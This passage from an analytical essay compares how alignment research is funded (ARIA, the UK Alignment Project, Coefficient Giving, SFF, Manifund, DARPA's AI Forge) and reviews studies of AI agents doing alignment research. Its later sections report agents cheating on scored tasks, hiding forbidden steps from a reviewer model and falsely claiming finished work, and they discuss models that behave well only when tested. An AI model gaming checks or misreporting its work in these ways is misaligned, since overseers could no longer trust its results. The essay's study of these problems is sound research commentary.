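The cancellation illustrates a strength of the ARPA model. Dalrymple had misjudged how fast AI would improve, noticed within two years, and stopped the largest award in his programme after a few conversations. DARPA's Explainable AI and IARPA's TrojAI kept their original aims while new kinds of AI model made much of their work outdated. A funder that had already signed a four-year grant would have found it harder to change its plans.

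The programme has largely set aside its most ambitious idea, that developers would agree to use the most powerful AI only with guarantees. A critic could argue that ARIA gave up on the problem it had set out to solve, since a verified firewall protects people from attackers who use AI but doesn't show that an AI system will do what its users intend. This criticism is partly unfair, because Dalrymple's first thesis also included defence against dangerous AI, and one aim of the new projects is to contain AI agents.

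The cancellation and the change of aim need separate justifications. The cancellation looks sound even if Dalrymple's new forecast is only partly right, because ARIA would have been paying for many skills that AI companies were already developing. The change of aim depends on judgements about open access to dangerous AI and international politics, and ARIA has published much less evidence for those judgements. If an agreement on gatekeepers is unlikely but would be extremely valuable, a funder that exists to take risks might have reason to keep trying.

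Outsiders cannot easily check either decision. ARIA is exempt from freedom of information requests, so it is hard to obtain the unjudged proposals or any record of what Dalrymple had expected AI models to do by late 2025. Written forecasts of the kind Adam Russell wanted at ARPA-H would have shown how far off he was.

The budget is hard to follow. The theory and software calls, the £18 million transfer and the £22 million for cybersecurity add up to £57.7 million. That would leave only £1.3 million of the £59 million for nine application teams and the social scientists, so some of these amounts have probably changed.

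ARIA could have made a bad decision just as quickly. In Dalrymple's account, nobody argued for going ahead with the award. An agency could ask one person to make the case for an award this large before cancelling it, which would take a few days and leave a record for outsiders to examine.

The cybersecurity projects should be easier to judge. Every eight weeks the red team will report which attacks it tried and which worked. If ARIA publishes those reports, outsiders can see how well the verified software resisted the attacks.

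## The Alignment Project and the philanthropic funders

Philanthropists pay for most of the alignment research done outside AI companies. Some let one or two people approve a grant, which gives those people as much discretion as a programme manager has. But these funders rarely hire for fixed terms, and they mostly leave the research to the people they fund. The British government's Alignment Project, by contrast, ties payments to milestones but lets reviewers choose the projects.

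### The July 2025 call

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Universities, companies and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed them 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for the timetable and 200 for the budget. AISI judged each expression of interest on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team and budget were sufficient to carry out the project.

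Applicants who passed had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor", an expert AISI assigned to them. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the proposals. Each of the project's other backers could also score them by its own criteria.

The timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* was quick for a government. Applications closed on 10 September, shortlisted applicants would hear a week later, and final decisions would follow between 5 and 19 November. AISI announced the awards in February 2026, more than five months after the deadline, though it may have told the winners earlier.

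The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one applicant in 13. About 59% of shortlisted applicants won a grant, compared with 24% of those who wrote full proposals for ARPA-E. Because AISI rejected most applicants before the shortlist, few researchers wasted weeks on a long proposal, but it turned down some 700 ideas based on about 1,200 words each.

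A research sponsor, like a programme manager, helps a team improve its plan before the funder commits any money, but a programme manager also chooses the team. Sponsors have no vote on the final decision, so they can't use one to favour proposals they helped to write. But this also excludes the person who knows a proposal best, and Ebrahimi and colleagues' study of DARPA suggests that such inside knowledge can be valuable.

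### Sixty projects and £27 million

AISI wanted projects on two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It divided the questions into problems for different academic disciplines. In the Alignment Project's launch post, AISI wrote that it had deliberately favoured areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

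The projects it chose are very different from one another:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their topics is what an AI system should remember and what it should forget.
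- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They want to know whether developers could use it to steer a model towards safer behaviour.

AISI's approach is closer to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's than to an ARPA programme's. It makes sense if nobody knows which discipline will help most, but AISI will learn little about which kind of project to fund more of, because there is no common measure for comparing, for example, a better theory of incentives with a more predictable training method.

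By the time of the awards, new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft joined at the same time, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backers. Other contributors include ARIA, the British research funder UKRI, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and several philanthropic and venture capital funds.

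AI companies are therefore helping to pay for research that is meant to be independent of them. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI joined as AISI was announcing the first awards, so it probably had little say in them. But each funder may use its own criteria, which gives partners some power over what they pay for. For example, Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR is funding four of the researchers through its own programme.

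Advisers and grantees also overlap. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and the non-profit he founded received a grant. The board guides the project's research focus and a separate panel assesses proposals, so he may have had no part in that decision. The field is so small that a funder that excluded everyone connected to an applicant would lose many of its best advisers.

### The second round

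When AISI announced the first awards, it promised that applications for the next round would open that summer, as did the government in its press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March, AISI still expected to reopen applications in the summer, according to its *Our priority research areas*.

The round did not open. By 13 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had changed the notice on its *The Alignment Project* page to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason on the page, but described the whole £27 million as already awarded, so a second round would presumably have needed new money.

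Researchers who planned to apply in the summer lost at least several months. The roughly 40 shortlisted applicants who were not funded the first time may have lost more, since they had already spent four weeks improving proposals they could have resubmitted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, which also uses research sponsors, but its grants are capped at £200,000.

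Uncertainty about later funding may also put people off difficult problems, as Manso's model suggests. A mathematician considering a move into alignment research would want to know whether anyone will fund her work after the first grant, and the Alignment Project has not been able to say.

### Coefficient Giving's grant officers

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

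In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), applicants first sent 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those it encouraged then sent a full proposal with a plan and a budget, and Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving it. A short video call might be enough for a small grant, while larger ones needed more discussion. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy told some applicants to revise their ideas and try again.

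The call was less open to unusual ideas than its size suggests. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list favoured areas its own evaluators knew well. It also marked three areas where it would be especially hard to persuade, and encouraged applicants to avoid them. One was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning entirely new approaches to controlling AI far more capable than people. One might expect a high-risk funder to demand less proof for work of this kind.

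Funders have a reasonable case for favouring work that their evaluators can already assess. An evaluator who knows a field can tell a promising idea from a bad one, and a new approach to superintelligence may produce no results to judge for years. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that even the ARPA model suits fields without measurable goals. But if funders support only what their evaluators can already assess, areas that lack evaluators will stay short of money.

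The call helped Coefficient more than triple its giving for technical AI safety. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that this giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. In September 2026, Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and building up the field, compared with $351 million in 2025 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

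A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the officer who investigated it. Some officers are former researchers. Max Nadeau worked on making AI models more robust and easier to interpret, and Jake Mendel was a scientist at Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models.

Two people can act quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after its first conversation with him. He wants to set up an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. In July 2026, Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit that had existed for about a month and plans to use AI to speed up theoretical alignment research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the whole process took six weeks. The grant is more than four times as large as the Alignment Project's first round.

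Coefficient's funding of Resolution also shows that it can be much bolder than it was in its 2025 call. Resolution's aim is close to the moonshots that the call discouraged, but Coefficient already had confidence in the people behind it. Resolution is guaranteed $108 million and will get the other $52 million only if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. These conditions limit how much Coefficient could waste if Resolution fails to grow. Unlike most ARPA milestones, they do not depend on whether the research works.

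### Officers who look for gaps

Coefficient's officers also start projects themselves. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a listing for a training fellowship, describes this "active grantmaking" as including helping to found organisations and persuading researchers to take up neglected work. ARPA-E's programme managers do something similar when they look for white space.

Berger wants grant officers to show more of a programme manager's initiative without taking the control, and he accepts that these aims are in tension. He admires officers who take responsibility for a whole problem, and believes that many of Coefficient's best grants went to organisations it had first helped to create. But he warns against becoming a "strategic funder" that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. DARPA's performers often are contractors, carrying out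 a plan that someone else designed.

The choice depends partly on who knows more. If a grantee understands the problem better than the officer, as Berger thinks is often the case, quarterly instructions would do harm. But an officer who sees 30 projects may notice that two teams are about to make the same mistake, and a funder that never interferes can't act on that.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure

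The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several people for advice but doesn't average their opinions. It began in 2019, and its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By the end of 2025 it had organised about $152 million in gifts and grants, including $35 million that year, according to a copy of its home page kept by Longterm Wiki.

Its method is called the S-process, short for "simulation process". As *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* explains, each adviser, or "recommender", estimates the value of giving each applicant a first sum of money, and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more. The recommenders discuss and revise their estimates. Each donor then decides how far to rely on each recommender, and a computer works out how the money would be divided, though donors can still change the result.

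A simplified case shows how this differs from an average. Two recommenders, Ann and Ben, each direct $100,000 and rate the value of each extra $100,000 from 0 to 10.

| Use of $100,000 | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant to a solid project | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second grant to the same project | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Grant to an unusual project | 10 | 0 | 5 |

A funder that followed the average would give all $200,000 to the solid project. In the S-process, Ann's share goes to the unusual project and Ben's to the solid one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* confirms that the fund intentionally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes a little.

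ARPA-E's managers seemed to favour proposals with a champion too, but they could read the comments and ignore an enthusiast who had missed a fatal flaw. The S-process relies on discussion to catch such mistakes. If Ben explains why he gave the unusual project a zero, Ann may lower her score, but if she doesn't, the project still gets her money. That is acceptable if the worst outcome is a wasted $100,000, but more worrying if Ben gave the zero because he thinks the project is dangerous.

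Open Philanthropy saw in an early competition for AI safety grants how much one advocate can change. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and ten did. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. Four eventually won grants, so the other reviewers came to support some ideas they might have rejected at the start. The results of those four projects would be a better test of his judgement.

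The S-process is slow. Applications for SFF's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, and SFF planned to announce its recommendations between September and November. SFF makes quicker "speculation grants" outside the process for applicants who can't wait. A new fund called Lightcone Commons uses the same procedure but plans four rounds a year, with about two months between each deadline and the recommendations.

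### Regranting at Manifund

Regranting involves even fewer people in each decision. Manifund, a funding platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, gives chosen "regrantors" a budget that each decides alone how to spend. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of grantmakers, reports that Manifund can make a grant within days and does everything in public. In 2025 Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in total, an average of about $26,000. These figures include money that other funds gave through the platform.

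A regrantor resembles the officials in ARPA's old computing office who could agree a project over the telephone. Regranting also uses what researchers know about one another. A regrantor may have worked with a promising student who has no publications and would do badly in front of a panel. The danger is favouritism, which Yerger suspected at DARPA. Publishing every grant helps outsiders notice favouritism, but it doesn't reveal the people whom the regrantor didn't know and never considered.

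Small grants limit the damage from a bad choice. A regrantor who wastes $26,000 has lost less than a fifteenth of an average Alignment Project grant, but that sum is also too small to start a research organisation. Resolution plans to work at both scales by regranting a little of its $160 million to other researchers.

### How much of the ARPA model they use

The four funders differ most in how many people have to agree to a grant.

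| Funder | Money and grants | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million, 60 projects (first round) | A panel, and sometimes partner funders | Planned: 8 to 10 weeks after the deadline |
| Coefficient Giving | $157 million, over 200 grants (technical AI safety, 2025) | The investigating officer and usually one other person | About two months in the 2025 call; as little as 12 days in 2026 |
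| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million, 89 grants (2025) | Several recommenders, then the donors | Months |
| Manifund | $6 million, 234 grants (2025) | One regrantor, for regrants | Days |

None of these funders copies ARPA's fixed terms. Coefficient praises staff who have worked on the same problems for many years, and Berger credits one officer, hired in 2015, with improving billions of animals' lives. SFF's recommenders serve for one round at a time, but they don't manage the projects they choose. Long service keeps knowledge in the organisation, whereas DARPA has to buy it from contractors. But a grantee who disappoints an officer may have to deal with the same person for a decade, and an officer's blind spots affect grants for as long as she stays in the job.

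Active management is rare too. The Alignment Project comes closest, because AISI pays teams monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and research sponsors may hold reviews. At the end, AISI checks whether each team has achieved all the agreed outcomes. Teams may therefore promise only what they are sure to deliver, as Martin Marietta did. The application guidance does not explain whether a sponsor could redirect a project whose original question turned out to be the wrong one.

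Coefficient can stop supporting a project by not renewing its grant. It would not have to wait long, because grants for single projects in the 2025 call would usually last six months to two years. SFF and Manifund have too few people to do much more. Manifund has one full-time staff member on AI safety, who could not review 234 projects every quarter.

Little is known about failures at any of these funders. Berger's letter describes the early grants that succeeded, including $250,000 in 2019 for what became MATS, a training programme that had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. But MATS, like DARPA's famous inventions, was chosen as an example after it had succeeded, so readers cannot tell how many other $250,000 grants failed.

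AISI will receive a final report from every project, and if it publishes them, the reports could become the field's best record of failure. Manifund is open about its grants, so a researcher should be able to follow them up too. Others could learn the most from Coefficient because it has made the most grants. Its officers could write down what they expect from each grant, as Adam Russell proposed for ARPA-H.

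### A few related funders

By the figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the 11 funders it lists gave roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025, of which Coefficient gave about $400 million, or just over 70%. These rough estimates cover policy and training as well as research, leave out governments, and count some money twice when one fund gives to another.

There are also fewer independent sources of money than funders, because some of the funders support one another. Lightcone Commons got its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and another fund on the list. Coefficient has supported BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants itself. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives through Manifund and also backs the Alignment Project.

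This kind of dependence can defeat the purpose of having several funders. Suppose an unusual project has a 20% chance of persuading any one of five funders. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is about 67%. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance is still 20%. A grantee that relies on one funder may also hesitate to criticise it, or to tell it that a favoured approach has failed. Resolution, whose only funder is Coefficient, says it wants to raise money from several sources later.

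Berger answers that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well and funds a range of approaches. A large funder can do this internally if its officers disagree and can act without one another's consent, and Coefficient's approval rule now lets its officers come close to acting independently. Size also helps, since none of the smaller funders could have given Resolution $160 million. But officers who share an employer, a donor and a social circle will probably make some of the same mistakes.

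Funding may also be becoming less concentrated. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, of which Coefficient would give a little over half. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was on course for $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation for $250 million. In 2025, Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all the causes it supports.

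The new money creates a different dependence, on donors whose wealth comes from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Resolution expects another wave of donations after Anthropic sells shares to the public. These donors may know the technology well and care about its risks, but they would lose money if research showed that the companies ought to slow down. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits for AI and ways to switch it off, so research on those topics has at least one possible funder.

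## Proposals for a larger alignment funder, and who would staff it

A government could fund alignment research without relying on donors whose wealth comes from AI companies. The United States has made a small start. In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for a "technology development program led by DARPA" on interpretability, control and robustness, according to DARPA's guide for applicants. The proposal was one sentence long and included no budget. It led to AI Forge, which has a DARPA programme manager, although a council chooses the projects.

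### From one sentence to AI Forge

Policy groups welcomed the item. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, read it as a call for "major investment". Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, called it "great to see" but wanted the government to add research that industry neglects, such as work on how AI agents interact. DARPA later made defending groups of agents one of AI Forge's 15 challenges.

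The investment in AI Forge is modest so far. A Department of War statement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, puts it at $40 million but doesn't specify the period. Coefficient Giving gave almost four times as much for technical AI safety in 2025 alone.

Matthew Marge, the programme manager, wrote a letter inviting universities to take part in AI Forge. He described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which reproduces the letter on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, calls AI Forge a "crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

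*About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, describes the selection process. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. Riverside Research, which administers the programme, passes the abstracts to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. In the first cycle, a winning team could get up to $1.5 million, including overheads, plus computing costs. Winning teams have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council. New calls should follow about every six months, and unsuccessful teams can apply again.

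At that cap, $40 million would pay for about 26 projects, before the cost of computing and administration. The awards are generous per year compared with ARPA-E's, which give a team about $3 million over three years. But a professor who needs to hire a researcher may spend several months of a one-year project recruiting.

Each university can submit only one abstract, so the universities do part of the selection. A university with five strong alignment groups has to drop four of them before DARPA reviews any, while a university with one weak group can enter it. The lead researcher must be an American citizen or permanent resident, but needs to spend only a fifth of their time on the project. Non-profits that specialise in alignment can join only as a university's partner.

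In late August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, AI Forge had 129 participating institutions and no active projects. An ARPA-E manager may spend 18 months designing a programme, so this is not especially slow. But AI Forge doesn't give one expert the freedom to build a set of competing projects, if that was the aim. Marge can shape the challenges and the process, but the council has the final say on who gets the money.

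DARPA has a separate programme, CLARA, on AI systems that people can verify. It aims to combine machine learning and logical reasoning in one system that can learn flexibly and still prove that its conclusions follow (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). CLARA is closer to the original Safeguarded AI than to most of AI Forge.

### Agreements with particular organisations

One proposal that does not involve a competition comes from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which has urged the federal government to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations. The organisations would try to make critical systems fail and study what happens inside them. This would bring in specialists whose participation AI Forge's rules limit, but the government would have to know in advance which organisations were worth an agreement.

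A focused research organisation would be well suited to continuing one part of TrojAI's work. Researchers developing ways to detect hidden behaviour need a steady supply of up-to-date models with deliberately planted failures, but TrojAI's testers could build very few large ones. One team with a few years' funding could build hundreds and keep the details of the planted failures secret.

Such an organisation is harder to stop once it exists. If ARIA had cancelled its £18 million award a year later, it might have had to close a new institution and dismiss its staff.

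### What would the milestones measure?

Alignment research has trouble meeting the first condition for the ARPA model, a mission that breaks down into measurable goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, explains why. Someone improving a model's ability at mathematics can train it, test it and try again. Someone checking whether a very advanced model is safe cannot put it in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers instead rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much the results reveal about the model they are worried about.

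More tests help less when they can all miss a dangerous model for the same reason. Suppose a developer runs three tests, each of which misses such a model 10% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, all three tests will miss it once in 1,000 times. But if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it may pass all three for that reason, and the chance of this could be as high as one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of mistake especially dangerous because the conclusion can be wrong even when every individual result is correct.

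A supporter of an alignment ARPA could reply that programme managers rarely measure their final aim. ARPA-E exists partly to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but its storage programme measured dollars per kilowatt-hour. An alignment manager could likewise ask teams to find 90% of the failures that another team has planted in a set of models, while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of the clean models. TrojAI showed that a funder can run such a contest for years.

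Unlike a battery that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour, which is useful to whoever buys it, a detector that finds planted failures is useful only if unplanted failures look similar, and meeting the milestone doesn't show that they do. The manager would have to set targets for finding planted failures and keep paying someone to check whether those failures still resemble real ones. AI Forge includes some of this work. DARPA wants tests that disrupt a model's surroundings without warning and keep changing, so that the model can't learn what to expect.

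### A three-year push or open-ended theory?

The ARPA model also needs a technology that exists but is little explored. Parts of alignment research fit this well. DARPA's guide describes research into what causes a model's decisions as promising, but still at the stage of academic demonstrations. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". A manager with money for ten teams could find out which of those directions produce useful results.

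Other parts of alignment may still lack the basic idea they need. Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress, despite considerable effort, on training AI systems to do tasks whose results people are bad at judging. Two approaches are to split the task into parts people can check and to have AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Neither has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weakness. A manager can't schedule when someone will have a new idea, so the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long appointments look better suited to this work than quarterly reviews.

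A whole field can also be wrong about what to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of it in 1887 and found none. By an ARPA agency's standards they missed their milestone, but the result did more for physics than most successful experiments. This supports funding risky experiments, provided the funder can recognise a valuable failure. However, physicists could believe in the aether for decades without hurting anyone, while an AI developer who wrongly believes that a system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

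### What companies already pay for

The third condition is a barrier that keeps private money away. AI companies have good commercial reasons to stop their models from flattering users, inventing facts or helping criminals, and they employ many of the people who know how. Public money for this work could replace what the companies would have spent. They have much less reason to pay for research that might show they should delay a product, or for methods that would mostly benefit a competitor.

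DARPA hopes that companies will eventually invest in problems they now neglect, once university teams have made the work less risky. Similar investment in alignment would give a funder something like the customer it lacks. The armed forces now account for only a small part of the demand for technologies such as computer chips, and Azoulay and colleagues argue that DARPA depends more on the military's clear mission than on its purchases as a customer. An alignment funder could have a clear mission too, but it still could not make developers use its results.

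The three conditions are hard to meet together. The failures that are easiest to measure are often ones that customers notice, so companies already work on them, while the theoretical work that companies neglect is the hardest to measure. An alignment ARPA would be most useful on problems such as hidden behaviour or secure enclosures for AI agents, where a tester can set a clear target but a company gains little by reaching it first. That is a narrower field than "alignment research", but probably wide enough for several programmes.

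### Staffing a £100 million programme

ARPA-E's ratios give a rough idea of how many people a larger funder would need. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was £5.6 million, or $7.5 million, and at that exchange rate £100 million is about $134 million.

| What £100 million would need | ARPA-E's ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Programme managers at one time | $30 million each | 4 or 5 |
| Research teams | $3 million each | About 45 |
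| Full proposals to choose from | 24% selected | About 190 |
| Concept papers, for programmes with a set target | 11% successful | About 400 |

The managers would also need support staff, perhaps 20 to 25 people at the highest ratio Adam Russell mentions. Managers on three-year terms would leave before their projects finished, so the funder might have to find nine or ten managers in all. If each manager handled £50 million, as ARIA's directors do, the funder would need only two at a time.

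Applicants seem plentiful, since the Alignment Project's first call attracted more than 800, twice as many as the estimate requires. But £100 million shared among 45 teams comes to about £2.2 million each, five times the average grant in that call. Many applicants may never have run a group with a budget that large.

Experienced people are scarcer, and expensive. For a 2026 study comparing AI agents with human experts, Anthropic researchers looked for people who had at least a year in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the problems in the study. The 28 they recruited averaged two and a half years' experience and earned $150 an hour, equivalent to about $300,000 for a full year, although short contracts usually pay more per hour than permanent jobs. At that rate, $3 million over three years would pay for three people and leave $300,000 for everything else. Forty-five teams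 of that size would employ 135 researchers. Newcomers from training programmes such as MATS could fill many of the junior posts, but each team would also need a leader.

Finding five good managers may be harder than finding the researchers. Azoulay and colleagues report that DARPA's staff often approach young researchers who have impressed them about becoming managers, and the agency can show candidates that former managers went on to run universities and laboratories. A new funder would have neither the contacts nor the former managers. Its managers would also need researchers to tell them about unpublished ideas, and researchers might be reluctant to do so if a manager is likely to join an AI company in three years.

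Each programme manager hired also means one fewer researcher. But the loss is small if the manager is good, because someone who would otherwise have led one team can make up for it by making ten other teams 10% more productive. A bad manager can make ten teams less productive by directing them to the wrong target.

### What automated researchers have done

AI systems may be able to do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on much smaller models.

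For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a new training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. It could then see every agent's results and try again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general ability.

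The score combined three to five tests and penalised uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two tests and none of it on a third would average 60% but score zero. Chen and colleagues also kept one test hidden, and on all ten problems the leading method improved the small model's result on it. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked with only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others.

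In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for the same tests as the agents. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

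Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good but chance typically moved each score by 5 percentage points, the best score would be about 13 points too high. That is too little to explain the gap on deception, though the agents' ability to try again might explain much of it.

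An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training. One human researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200.

Thirty new runs that each began from one of the human ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. This suggests that agents need little help choosing a method, though people had already decided which failures mattered, which tests measured them and what counted as cheating.

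Chen and colleagues detected cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the test or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The reviewer that had to approve each method's code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots, and the true rate of cheating could be higher.

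Two earlier projects had similar results. Wen and colleagues found that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used an agent to reduce a model's flattery, political bias and vulnerability to certain tricks for getting round its safeguards. Researchers linked to Anthropic carried out all three studies, and the company sells the model that did so well in the largest, so independent replication would be useful.

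### Who would check the work?

Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing tests partly because agents are safer to use on them. Bowkis and colleagues consider the rest of alignment research, where somebody has to judge whether a result means anything. They argue that agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence of safety even if none of them intends to deceive.

One reason is that if people reward an agent in training for research that looks right to them, the mistakes that survive will be the ones those people are worst at spotting. Agents also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test", which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. And agents built from the same model may all make the same error, so agreement among 20 of them could be only slightly stronger evidence than the opinion of one.

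Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, which were designed to provoke such behaviour. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of cases. A reviewer can catch this when the code doesn't run, but a false claim about what an experiment implies is much harder to detect.

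Agents could help with the checking too. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that agents could do a huge amount of work on testing and improving how people evaluate AI research. For example, a team could plant errors in 100 papers and measure how many a human reviewer finds with and without an AI assistant. An ARPA-style programme suits measurable problems like this one, although the planted errors may again be easier to find than real ones.

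Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role in the later stages of automation to that of a funding body, which judges the results of research it did not do and decides what to fund next. They identify tasks that people judge badly and agents cannot yet be trusted with. One of these is deciding which directions deserve more resources, which is also most of a programme manager's job.

Automation may therefore reduce the number of researchers a £100 million programme needs but increase the number of people it needs to judge their work. Chen and colleagues' agents produced roughly 150 methods for each of ten problems, or about 1,500 in total. Reading them all at half an hour each would take one person 750 hours, or nearly 19 working weeks. If each of the 45 teams used agents on that scale, five managers could not keep up, and the funder would have to hire more people able to judge the work,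 who are the hardest to find.

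## Research that can also do harm: a refused virus proposal and an AI toolkit

People who judge projects for a funder also have to ask whether a successful one could hurt someone. A failed battery project wastes a few million dollars of the funder's money, but dual-use research, whose results can be used for harm as well as good, can injure people who never agreed to take the risk. In an ARPA-style agency, much of this judgement falls to one programme manager. Jim Gimlett of DARPA had to make such a judgement in 2018, when he assessed DEFUSE, a proposal on bat coronaviruses.

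### How DARPA assessed DEFUSE

Gimlett, a physicist, had created a programme called PREEMPT to stop viruses spreading from animals to people. He described it to congressional staff in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Interview of Jim Gimlett* (2024). One of its two technical areas would estimate how likely a virus was to spread to people, and the other would look for ways to stop it in animals first.

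Before publishing the call, Gimlett's team studied the federal rules on dangerous research. He read them as not covering animal viruses that had not yet infected people. He worried that a research team could obey the rules, create something dangerous by accident and publish its genetic sequence the next day. DARPA had no formal way to restrict the publication of basic research, so the call required every applicant to submit a safety and communication plan, whichever virus they wanted to study.

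EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, proposed DEFUSE with partners that included the University of North Carolina and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It asked for $14.2 million, according to *Rejection of DEFUSE Project Proposal*, a summary by the campaign group DRASTIC. The team wanted to survey coronaviruses in Chinese bat caves and test ways of reducing infection in the bats. The proposal later became famous because of arguments about the origin of COVID-19, but it does not settle them.

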